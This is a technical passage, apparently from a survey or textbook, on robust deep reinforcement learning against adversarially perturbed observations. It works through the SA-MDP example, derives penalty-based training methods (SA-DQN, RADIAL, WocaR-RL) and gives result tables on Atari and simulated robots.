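In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that this fails in an SA-MDP. The environment has three states arranged in a circle, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100.

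Without an attacker, the best policy moves on in state 1 and stays in the other two, and it is worth 100 from any state. Now suppose an attacker can show the agent any of the three states at any time. In state 1 it shows state 2, so the agent stays. In states 2 and 3 it shows state 1, so the agent moves on. The agent chooses the wrong action every time and earns nothing.

A policy that tosses a fair coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the attack, because it ignores the observation and so the attacker can't influence it. The table gives the worst-case value of several policies from each state. The last two rows aren't in the original example but follow from the same rewards and transitions.

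| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

Any deterministic policy that stays in one state and moves on in another has value 0, because the attacker can always show it whichever state triggers the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move on", and each does worse than the coin-flip policy from at least one state.

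The example has no optimal stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current observation. An optimal policy would have to match "always stay" from states 2 and 3, where it earns the maximum of 100. It would therefore have to stay with certainty whenever it sees state 2 or 3, and also when it sees state 1, because the attacker can show state 1 while the agent is in state 2. But then it never leaves state 1 and earns 0 there, while the coin earns 50. Similarly, raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the return from states 2 and 3 but lowers it from state 1.

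This result depends on the agent having no memory. An agent that could remember its last reward could stay once and check whether it received a reward. If it did, it is in state 2 or 3 and should keep staying. If not, it is in state 1 and should move on once and then stay. This strategy earns a return of 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others, whatever the attacker shows. Zhang and colleagues suggest policies that use the agent's history for future work, but their own training methods use only policies that react to the current observation.

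### Where plain adversarial training goes wrong

The best robust policy is hard to define, let alone compute, so the simplest approach is to attack the agent during training and hope that it adapts. Agents trained this way did poorly. The Hopper agent described earlier earned 174 after training with attacks on half its steps, and only 6 with attacks on every step. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the nominal return fell from about 4,620 to −11 with half the steps attacked, and on Humanoid, a simulated human body, it fell from about 5,271 to 234.

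The agents didn't gain robustness in exchange. Under the strongest of five attacks, the Hopper agent that had been attacked on half its training steps earned 42, while the undefended agent earned 734.

The attack used in training was part of the problem. PPO estimates V(s) but not Q(s, a), so the attack searched for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in state ŝ, and the agent is still in s. An observation with a low value may well lead the agent to choose an action that works well in s. The agents therefore trained on perturbations that disturbed them but were not the most harmful ones.

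Training against a better attack did not solve the problem, though. Zhang and colleagues also tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that trains one network to output a single action and another, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a). The attack can use the critic to search for the observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. DDPG agents that faced this attack on half their training steps did worse than undefended agents on three of five tasks under the strongest test attack, and only slightly better on the other two. On Hopper, for example, they earned a reward of 41, compared with 606 for the undefended agents.

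Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way to protect the learning process for DQN. Their method, Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), uses two networks with the same architecture. The Q-network learns from unperturbed observations with the ordinary DQN loss. The student network learns to pick the action that the Q-network rates highest, and it plays the game both during training and afterwards. Only the student trains on perturbed observations, with the loss

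L = cross-entropy( S(ŝ), argmaxₐ Q(s, a) )

Here S(ŝ) is the student's output for an observation ŝ that PGD has altered to change the student's action. If the Q-network gives the highest value to "up" for the original frame, the student must also output "up" for the altered one. This is the same problem as adversarial training for a classifier, with the Q-network supplying the labels. The student's mistakes still affect which states the agent visits, but the perturbed observations are never used to calculate Q-values.

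Fischer and colleagues also trained a version with guaranteed bounds, replacing the attack with an interval loss much like those used for classifiers. For each state in 15 games, they measured the largest ε at which the bounds could prove that the action would not change. The average was 2.03/255 on Freeway and between 1.08/255 and 1.38/255 on Pong, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Boxing. For an ordinary DQN agent, it was practically zero on all five. An average above 1/255 can still include states with limits below 1/255. Pong's average, for example, would be the same if half the states had a limit of 2.15/255 and the rest had none.

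The drop in score that accompanied these proofs varied greatly by game. The average score fell from 33.0 to 32.5 on Freeway and from 95.9 to 90.5 on Boxing, but from 9,407 to 5,167 on RoadRunner and from 20.2 to 5.1 on Pong. Fischer and colleagues describe the scores as similar but slightly lower, which fits Freeway and Boxing better than RoadRunner and Pong.

### From changed actions to lost return

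RS-DQN needs a second network and a fixed list of actions to serve as labels, so it doesn't carry over directly to continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues instead train a single policy to keep its action probabilities stable, and justify this with a bound on how much an attacker can reduce its return.

The bound uses the total variation distance D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a policy chooses "up" and "down" with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when no action has a positive probability in both.

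Let J(π) be the nominal return, discounted, and J(π_wc) the worst-case return. Andam and colleagues, who corrected the original result in September 2026, give the bound as

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²] × average D_TV

At each state, D_TV is the largest distance that an allowed perturbation can produce. The average is over the states that the agent visits without an attack, and discounting gives earlier steps more weight.

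The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy acting on the true states and applies a general result for comparing two policies, which produces two terms. The first covers the immediate reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Changing an action can then change that step's reward by up to 2, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so this term is 200 times the average D_TV. The second term covers all later rewards, since a different action can lead to different states. It is 2γ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800, times the average D_TV. The two terms add up to 20,000 times the average D_TV.

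The formula squares 100 because an action can change at each of 100 steps, and each change can spoil 100 steps.

The original constant was 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|, because Zhang and colleagues had left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the first term. With these numbers it comes to 19,802, about 1% too low. The error makes no practical difference to training, but the original bound can fail. Consider an agent that earns 1 at every step until it takes a wrong action, after which it earns −1 at that step and forever. Without an attack it never errs. Under attack it errs with probability δ at each step, so D_TV = δ and the expected loss is

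2δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)]

For δ = 0.00001 the loss is 0.1998. The original constant allows a loss of at most 0.1980, while the corrected one allows 0.2.

The same example shows that the constant can't be much smaller in general, since at δ = 0.001 the agent loses 18.2 and the bound is 20. In most tasks the agent loses less, because a robot that applies a slightly wrong torque at one step can often correct it at the next, but the bound also has to hold for tasks where such errors can't be corrected.

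This makes the bound too loose to use as a certificate in most cases. With rewards between −1 and 1, the discounted return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower it by more than 200. The bound improves on this limit only if the average D_TV is below 200/20,000 = 0.01. For a DQN agent, D_TV is 1 at states where an attacker can change the action and 0 elsewhere, so the attacker must be limited to changing the action on fewer than 1% of steps. Even for the BankHeist agent mentioned earlier, with an ACR of 0.984, the bound would be about 320 if every uncertified action could change, which is still above 200.

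The form of the bound still matters for training because it shows which quantity to reduce. The original version used the largest D_TV over all states, which is impossible to compute for a large environment. Training sums the penalty over states the agent has visited, and the average in the corrected version matches this more closely. A small mismatch remains because those states come from the policy before its latest update. Andam and colleagues show that this adds a term proportional to the distance between the old and new policies. PPO's clipping discourages large updates, but the penalty does not include this term. Andam and colleagues also derive related bounds that combine this penalty with others.

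### Penalties for three algorithms

For PPO, the total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a quantity that limits it. Pinsker's inequality states that D_TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A PPO policy for continuous actions outputs the mean μ(s) of a bell curve, whose covariance Σ they take to be the same for all observations. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed policies then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty is

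R_PPO = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The first Σ is a sum over visited states, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Suppose the action is a single torque with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a perturbation moves its mean by 0.1. The KL divergence is ½ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.02. Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most 0.1, and the true value is about 0.08. To get the distance below 0.01, the mean would have to move by less than about 0.0125.

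Dividing by the variance makes a given movement count less when the agent's actions are very random. This follows from the bound, since two wide bell curves overlap more than two narrow ones with the same distance between their centres.

DDPG outputs a single action with no randomness, which makes the total variation distance useless. The distance between two different actions is 1, whether they differ by a hair or by the full range of the motor. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a version of the policy that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. If a perturbation moves the action by a small distance d, the total variation distance between the noisy policies is about 0.4 d/σ. (Their formula has twice this value because it omits the usual factor of ½, but the weight on the penalty absorbs the difference.) Dropping the constants leaves

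R_DDPG = Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂

The penalty depends only on the distance between the two actions, so training with it needs no added noise. But the bound on lost return applies only to the noisy policy, not to an agent that acts without noise.

With DQN, a perturbation either changes the highest-rated action or it doesn't, so D_TV is 1 or 0. A step from 0 to 1 gives the optimizer no gradient to follow. The penalty therefore uses the Q-values themselves:

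R_DQN = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the action that the network prefers for the unperturbed observation, and c is a small positive constant. Suppose the agent prefers "up", and under the worst allowed perturbation "up" has a Q-value of 4.1 and "down" has 3.9. The difference is 3.9 − 4.1 = −0.2, so the action doesn't change. If c = 0.5, training can still reduce the penalty by widening the gap, but the penalty stops falling once the difference reaches −0.5.

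This penalty resembles the margin losses for classifiers, except that the label a* comes from the network being trained. Early in training, the network's preferred action is often bad, so there is little point in making that choice stable. For DQN, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raised ε gradually over the next 4 million, and trained at the full ε for the last half million. For DDPG, they used the penalty only in the second half of training.

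The resulting methods, SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN, each add a penalty to the usual loss with a fixed weight. None of the three penalties accounts for how much worse the outcome would be if the action changed. In a game, swapping two nearly equivalent moves is penalized as much as swapping a safe move for a fatal one if the Q-values cross by the same amount under the perturbation.

### Searching for the worst perturbation or bounding it

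Zhang and colleagues tried both ways of handling the maximum in each penalty, gradient search and convex relaxation.

For DQN, the gradient search is PGD. PPO and DDPG need a different method because PGD can't move if it starts from the true observation. The penalty measures how far the action moves, so it has its minimum of zero at ŝ = s, where its gradient is also zero. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) solves this by adding random noise to every gradient step, which moves the search away from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of SGLD for PPO and five for DDPG.

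Suppose the worst perturbation would move a robot's action by 0.3. A gradient search might find one that moves it by 0.2, while a relaxation might prove only that the movement is at most 0.6. Training reduces whichever number is used in the loss. If it reduces the relaxation's bound to 0.1, the true maximum is guaranteed to be at most 0.1. Reducing the search result to 0.1 gives no such guarantee, because the search may have missed worse perturbations, but it also pushes the network less strongly to become insensitive to its input.

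The relaxation in these experiments combined IBP with the tighter linear bounds that a verifier obtains by working backwards through the layers. Zhang and colleagues considered IBP alone too loose and unstable for training, although it gave the best results in the later work on classifiers. The extra computation was practical because policy networks are small. On one graphics card, an Atari agent took about 15 hours to train with ordinary DQN, 40 with gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation. In the robot tasks, simulating the robot often took more time than training the network.

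### Results on Atari games

The table shows nominal return, return under a ten-step PGD attack, and ACR, in that order. The budget is 1/255 per pixel, and each figure comes from 50 episodes.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with half of frames attacked | 10.1 / −21.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0.0 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0 | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0 |
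| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 / 1.000 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 1.000 | 1,235 / 1,232 / 0.984 | 44,638 / 44,732 / 0.475 |

Plain adversarial training failed again. Its agents learned to play to some extent, but the attack reduced their scores almost to the minimum. Both versions of SA-DQN did far better, and on Pong they differ only in ACR.

On the other games, convex relaxation also led to higher scores under attack. The largest difference was on RoadRunner, where the agent trained with gradient search lost 40% of its score and the one trained with convex relaxation lost nothing. On Freeway, the nominal return was lower with convex relaxation (30.0) than for an undefended agent (34.0), but the undefended agent scored 0 under attack.

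Zhang and colleagues also compare SA-DQN with the version of RS-DQN trained on attacks. Under attack, RS-DQN scored 18.1 on Pong, 32.5 on Freeway, 191 on BankHeist and 5,753 on RoadRunner. SA-DQN with convex relaxation did better on every game except Freeway, even though RS-DQN faced a weaker, four-step attack. However, the two groups' baselines were very different. On BankHeist, the undefended DQN agent of Fischer and colleagues scored 222 after 4 million frames of training, while that of Zhang and colleagues scored 1,308 after 6 million. Most of the gap on this game is therefore due to how well the underlying agents had learned to play.

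The RS-DQN figures also come from an experiment in which an attacker interfered with both training and testing. Without the interference in training, RS-DQN scored 9,293 on RoadRunner under the same test attack, but only 121 on BankHeist. The comparison shows that a second network isn't necessary, but it doesn't establish that a direct penalty works better than a student network.

### Results on simulated robots

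For continuous actions, the next table gives the nominal return followed by the lowest return under five attacks. The budgets apply to normalized observations, whose coordinates all have a similar scale. The PPO figures come from one agent per setting, and each DDPG figure comes from the agent with the median attacked return among 11.

| Task | ε | Undefended | Gradient search | Convex relaxation |
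|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
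| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

Both versions of the penalty raised the attacked return on every task. Gradient search did better than convex relaxation on six of the eight, the reverse of the Atari results, but many of these differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. On Humanoid, for example, the attacked returns had standard deviations of more than 1,100. The reversal may be because the budgets are larger relative to the observations than the 1/255 of a pixel's range used on Atari. Relaxations become looser as the budget grows, so the relaxation penalty may have suppressed useful reactions along with harmful ones.

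Convex relaxation still has an advantage when someone needs a proof. The guaranteed bounds on an undefended DDPG agent's action usually covered almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even with a tighter verifier, whereas plain IBP gave useful limits on how far an SA-DDPG agent's action could move.

The penalty sometimes also improved the nominal return, most clearly on Humanoid, where each observation contains 376 numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 Humanoid agents with each method, and SA-PPO did consistently better. They had searched for new settings for ordinary PPO after the published ones gave a return of only about 2,000, so the undefended agents were not simply badly tuned. They kept ordinary PPO's settings for SA-PPO and tuned only the weight of the penalty.

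The returns measured under attack are less reliable, because they depend on the attacks available in 2020. When Andam and colleagues trained a Walker2d agent with the same kind of penalty and tested it with learned attackers at the same budget, its return fell from 6,129 to 401.

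## Losses that weigh a changed action by its cost

An attack that makes an agent swap one good action for an equally good one does no harm. For example, while the ball is far away in Pong, moving up instead of down barely affects the score, but SA-DQN still penalizes the swap. Preventing harmless swaps makes the network less responsive to what it observes. RADIAL (Robust Adversarial Loss), by Oikarinen and colleagues, therefore weights each possible swap by the return the agent would lose. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also accounts for attacks that could follow the swap.

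### The overlap loss

RADIAL minimizes κL_nom + (1 − κ)L_adv, where L_nom is the ordinary loss and L_adv is computed from guaranteed bounds. Oikarinen and colleagues used κ = 0.8 for DQN on Atari and 0.5 for PPO. For DQN, the adversarial loss at each step is

L_adv = Σ_y D(y) · max{ 0, Q̄(y) − Q̲(a) + ½D(y) },  D(y) = max{ 0, Q(a) − Q(y) }

Here a is the action taken, y runs over the other actions, Q̄(y) is the guaranteed upper bound on the Q-value of y, and Q̲(a) is the guaranteed lower bound on the Q-value of a. D(y) is the estimated cost of taking y instead of a. Training treats D(y) as a constant, so minimizing the loss does not push the two Q-values together.

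Suppose the agent moves up, with a Q-value of 10 and a lower bound of 8. "Down" has a Q-value of 6 and an upper bound of 8.5, so it contributes 4 × (8.5 − 8 + 2) = 10 to the loss. "Stay" has a Q-value of 9.9 and an upper bound of 11, so it contributes 0.1 × (11 − 8 + 0.05) = 0.305. "Stay" accounts for only 3% of the loss, even though its interval overlaps much more with the interval for "up".

SA-DQN's hinge penalty counts only the largest crossing. With the same bounds, "down" can exceed "up" by 0.5 and "stay" can exceed it by 3, so the penalty is 3, all from "stay". The optimizer would then reduce only the "stay" crossing, even though a swap to "stay" loses 0.1 and a swap to "down" loses 4.

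RADIAL computes the bounds with IBP. The network in these experiments computes each action's Q-value as the state's value plus that action's advantage. The state's value is the same for every action and can't change how the actions rank, so RADIAL bounds only the advantages.

The term ½D(y) is a margin. The action is safe once the intervals stop overlapping, but the loss reaches zero only when the gap between them is at least half the difference in Q-values. The network can always meet this requirement at ε = 0, where the gap equals the whole difference. Agents trained without a margin were not robust enough.

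A fixed margin can force a network to distort its Q-values. If "up" is really worth 10 and "stay" 9.9, accurate Q-values can't have a gap of 1. Oikarinen and colleagues describe SA-DQN as requiring that gap. On an episode of Freeway, they found that SA-DQN's Q-values were consistently higher than the discounted return that followed, and by a larger amount than RADIAL's were. This fits the explanation, though it is only one episode.

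RADIAL is sensitive to the size of its margin. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the factor ½ with ¾, the agent earned 896 on BankHeist and 4,870 on RoadRunner, with or without an attack. They think training had collapsed to a simple policy, which would explain why no attack changed the score. With a factor of ¼, the BankHeist agent did almost as well as before, but the RoadRunner agent's nominal return fell from 44,495 to 20,385. They had chosen ½ for simplicity and hadn't tuned it. It worked on four games, but another game might need a different value.

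The weights also depend on accurate Q-values. If the network overestimates the Q-value of a dangerous action, D(y) is too small and the loss barely penalizes a switch to that action. The penalty also vanishes when the agent has taken the action with the lowest Q-value, as it sometimes does when exploring, because D(y) is then zero for every alternative. A version that also penalizes overlap in this case scored 1,305 instead of 1,183 on BankHeist under attack at 5/255, but it did worse on RoadRunner at every attack budget.

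The IBP bounds are guaranteed, but where the loss has allowed the bounds of two similar actions to overlap, a verifier can't certify that the policy will keep its original action. The claim that swapping these actions is harmless rests on D(y), a learned estimate whose accuracy nobody has proved.

### Bounding the ordinary loss

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a more direct approach for DQN, replacing the ordinary loss with a guaranteed upper bound on it. For the action taken, this bound uses whichever end of the Q-value's interval is farther from the training target. For every other action, it adds the squared distance from the Q-value to the farther end of its interval. It therefore penalizes wide intervals even when they lie so far below the best action's interval that an attack could not change the choice of action. This approach did worse than the overlap loss on all four games.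 On Freeway the nominal return was 21.8, compared with 33.2 for the overlap loss, and on RoadRunner an attack at 1/255 cut the return from 40,815 to 4,240.

For continuous actions, however, bounding the loss is the more natural choice. A PPO policy for a robot outputs the centre of a bell curve rather than a separate value for each action, so there are no separate intervals to keep apart. RADIAL-PPO instead starts from the PPO loss for a single step:

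L = −min{ ρA, clip(ρ)A }

A is the estimated advantage of the action taken, ρ is the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip(ρ) keeps that ratio within fixed limits. RADIAL replaces the new probability with the lowest value that a perturbation could give it if the advantage is positive, and with the highest if the advantage is negative.

Suppose the bell curve for a torque is centred at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent drew 0.3. IBP shows that no allowed perturbation can move the centre outside the range from 0 to 0.4. If the torque had a positive advantage, the worst centre is 0, which multiplies the probability density at 0.3 by 0.85. If it had a negative advantage, the worst centre is 0.3, which multiplies the density by 1.02.

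The advantage here serves as D(y). If the old and new policies start out the same and the advantage is 2, the perturbation raises the loss from −2 to about −1.70. If the advantage is 0.02, the same perturbation raises the loss by only 0.003. Training therefore puts the most weight on keeping perturbations from changing the actions that matter most to the return.

No allowed perturbation can push the PPO loss above RADIAL's bound. But this loss is only used to compute the next policy update. It uses estimated advantages for the actions the agent sampled, so a low value doesn't certify anything about an episode's return.

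Oikarinen and colleagues also adapted the overlap loss to A3C, a policy-gradient method that outputs a probability for each action in these games. Differences in probability replace D(y), and the loss measures overlap between the scores that the network converts into probabilities. A difference in probability is a rougher estimate of the return lost by changing an action than a difference in Q-values, because a policy may strongly prefer one of two nearly equivalent actions.

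### RADIAL on Atari games

For DQN, Oikarinen and colleagues started from the standard agents that Zhang and colleagues had released and trained them for another 4.5 million steps, gradually raising ε to 1/255. They tested the resulting agents with ten-step PGD attacks at ε values of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. Each cell in the table gives the mean return over 20 runs with no attack and at each of these three values.

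| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,238 / 1,237 / 1,213 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,183 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 30.0 / 30.1 / 27.7 | 33.2 / 33.4 / 33.4 / 29.1 |
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.0 / −19.8 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.0 / 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 / 44,300 / 20,170 / 3,350 | 44,495 / 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 |

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN perform similarly at the perturbation budget used in training. They differ most clearly at larger budgets, on Pong and RoadRunner. On RoadRunner at 3/255, SA-DQN loses more than half of its nominal return, while RADIAL-DQN loses 11%.

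On Freeway, the PGD attack slightly raised both agents' scores. PGD is designed only to change the action, and the new action may be better than the old one. Oikarinen and colleagues take this as evidence that PGD is a weak test, and they propose the greedy worst-case reward, a more pessimistic measure based on guaranteed bounds.

In the RADIAL experiments, undefended A3C agents withstood small attacks. Under attacks of size 1/255, the A3C agent on RoadRunner scored 31,040, compared with 34,420 without an attack, while an undefended DQN agent scored zero. The researchers suggest that the A3C network's pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, remove the effect of many small changes, and that randomness in A3C's training also helps. A comparison between a robust DQN agent and a robust A3C agent therefore partly reflects differences between their networks.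 At 5/255, the undefended A3C agent's score fell to 350, while the one trained with RADIAL scored 31,545.

RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours to train on the researchers' hardware, including the standard training, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN. Much of the difference comes from using IBP alone. SA-DQN can't always rely on plain IBP, since it scored zero on BankHeist when trained that way, with or without an attack. Tighter bounds helped RADIAL little, raising its nominal return on Freeway from 33.2 to 34.0 but lowering it on RoadRunner from 44,495 to 35,240.

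### New levels and simulated robots

An Atari agent always plays much the same game, so its robustness might depend on having seen similar screens in training. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on ProcGen, a set of games in which a program generates the levels. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game, again raising ε to 1/255, and evaluated them for 1,000 episodes on levels drawn from the game's full range. The table lists returns in the same order as before.

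| Game | PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 26.1 / 22.5 / 13.5 / 8.5 | 26.1 / 26.1 / 25.9 / 25.8 |
| CoinRun | 6.7 / 5.2 / 3.6 / 3.4 | 6.7 / 6.7 / 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Jumper | 4.2 / 3.9 / 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 / 3.8 / 3.6 |

On levels the RADIAL agents hadn't trained on, the attack barely affected them, even when its perturbation limit was five times the one used in training. The evidence for RADIAL's apparent lack of effect on unattacked CoinRun scores is weaker, because the agents always took their most probable action in these tests. When they sampled their actions instead, ordinary PPO scored 8.0 on new CoinRun levels without an attack, and RADIAL-PPO scored 7.1. On Jumper's training levels, RADIAL-PPO's nominal return was about two points lower than ordinary PPO's. Training took about eight hours per agent with RADIAL-PPO, compared with four for ordinary PPO.

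On simulated robots, the researchers used the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which changes the action as much as it can. They trained policies for an attack budget of 0.075 on Walker2d and Hopper and 0.15 on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot. Each table cell lists the return with no attack and at budgets of 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.15.

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
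| Walker2d | 3,635 / 1,969 / 1,283 / 670 | 3,776 / 3,924 / 3,264 / 3,652 | 5,252 / 5,108 / 4,475 / 3,895 |
| Hopper | 2,741 / 2,034 / 1,524 / 970 | 3,585 / 3,365 / 3,165 / 2,248 | 3,738 / 3,685 / 3,252 / 2,499 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,566 / 5,518 / 5,179 / 1,484 | 4,175 / 4,169 / 4,179 / 4,173 | 4,724 / 4,630 / 4,480 / 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO does best at every perturbation size on Walker2d and Hopper, though some of the gaps on Hopper are within the noise. On Half-Cheetah, the undefended agent does best up to a perturbation size of 0.075 and then collapses, and SA-PPO leads slightly at 0.15.

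The MAD attack doesn't account for what happens after the changed action. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a small test of an attack that uses a learned model of the robot to predict three steps ahead and push it as far as possible from its intended path. At a perturbation size of 0.075, this attack reduced returns about as much as MAD did. They regard the result as preliminary because the attack was still designed to divert the robot rather than make it fail.

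### The actions an attacker could force

RADIAL's Q-values estimate the return after a swap, assuming no further attacks. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent walking home. It can take either of two routes safely if there is no attack, but one passes a bomb, where a small change of action is fatal. Making the agent's actions more stable reduces this risk, but taking the other route may be better. Their method, Worst-case-aware Robust RL (WocaR-RL), estimates each action's value assuming the attacks continue, and trains the agent to prefer actions that keep this value high.

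The method begins by working out which actions an attacker could force. For a state s, this set contains every action that the policy would choose for some observation within the budget:

A_adv(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ in B(s) }

The policy here is the deterministic one that the agent uses after training. When the policy is a neural network, the exact set of actions it could choose under a perturbed input is too hard to compute, but guaranteed bounds give a larger set that is certain to contain it. With a fixed list of actions, this larger set excludes an action only if its upper bound is below another action's lower bound. With continuous actions, the set contains everything between the lower and upper bounds on the policy's output.

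The worst-case value Q_wc(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a now and faces the strongest attack at every later step. It satisfies

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ R + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. This is the SA-MDP equation for worst-case value, rewritten for a deterministic policy. The attacker's choice among observations becomes a choice among the actions they would cause. As with the earlier equation, repeating the calculation from any starting guess converges to the true values. With the larger set in place of the exact one, it converges to a lower bound, because extra actions can only reduce the minimum.

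In the bomb example, suppose each route ends after one more action and γ = 0.99. On the short route, the agent can go straight, which is worth 9, or swerve into the bomb, which is worth −10. On the long route, the two actions are worth 8 and 7. An attacker can force either action on either route. Without an attack, the short route is worth 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and the long one 7.92, so ordinary training prefers the short one. The worst-case values are −9.9 and 6.93, which strongly favour the long route.

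RADIAL would give the swerve a weight of 19, so training would strongly discourage it. But if the bounds still overlapped after training, the overlap loss would not steer the agent the other way.

### Learning the worst-case value

WocaR-RL trains a second network, the worst-case critic, on transitions the agent has already collected. This avoids training an attacker to find the strongest attack directly, which would need many extra runs in the environment. For each transition, the target is the reward plus γ times the lowest value the critic gives to any action an attacker could force in the next state. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's output and this target, much like DQN, which uses the highest value in its target.

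Finding the lowest value is simple when there is a fixed list of actions. For continuous actions, Liang and colleagues searched the interval with 50 steps of gradient descent, which took 18% of the total training time.

The exact calculation would give a certified lower bound on the discounted return in an environment small enough to list every state and transition probability, but the critic gives only an estimate. Its values can be too high or too low because it is a neural network fitted to a sample of transitions, and the policy keeps changing while the critic is being trained. For continuous actions, gradient descent can also miss the lowest value in the interval, which makes the target too high.

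Even the set of forceable actions may not have been guaranteed to be complete in the robot experiments. Liang and colleagues describe computing this set with IBP, but their implementation notes for PPO instead mention PGD, which can miss actions that an attacker could force.

During training on Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimates followed the same trend as the return under the strongest attack available, which makes them useful for training. But the training algorithm normalizes rewards, so the estimates were on a different scale and can't be read as returns. A verifier can still certify individual actions after training, but Liang and colleagues report returns under attack rather than certification rates.

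### The policy term and the state weight

The policy then learns from the critic through an additional loss:

L_wst = −(average over states of) Σₐ π(a | s) Q_wc(s, a)

If the agent in the example chooses each route half the time, the loss is −(0.5 × (−9.9) + 0.5 × 6.93) = 1.49. If it takes the short route only 10% of the time, the loss falls to −5.25. For PPO, the method multiplies the worst-case value by κ_wst and adds it to the advantage inside the usual clipped loss. Andam and colleagues point out that subtracting the state's worst-case value, which gives a worst-case advantage, leaves the gradient of the unclipped loss unchanged.

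The weight κ_wst sets how much nominal return the agent will give up for safety. In the example, the short route is better by 0.99 without an attack and worse by 16.83 in the worst case, so the long route scores higher overall once κ_wst exceeds about 0.06. Liang and colleagues raised the weight gradually during training, to 0.8 on three robot tasks and 0.5 on Ant. When they varied the weight, settings with higher worst-case returns had lower nominal returns.

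For DQN, they keep the ordinary Q-network and train a separate one to choose actions, using a mixture of ordinary and worst-case values.

WocaR-RL also penalizes changes in the action, as Zhang and colleagues did, but multiplies the penalty at each state by

w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In Pong, the weight was highest when the ball was close to the agent's paddle. For PPO, which has no ordinary Q-values, the method uses the difference between the state's ordinary value and the critic's lowest value.

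This weighting is coarser than RADIAL's. In the earlier example with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 6, w(s) is 4 whether the action changes from "up" to "stay" or from "up" to "down". RADIAL would weight these changes by 0.1 and 4, respectively. WocaR-RL's weight therefore identifies the states where a mistake could lose a lot of value, while the critic distinguishes between the actions.

Liang and colleagues compute the penalty on changed actions with a gradient search in their algorithm for PPO, but specify convex relaxation in their implementation notes. It is therefore unclear whether this part of the training used guaranteed bounds.

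### WocaR-RL against stronger attacks

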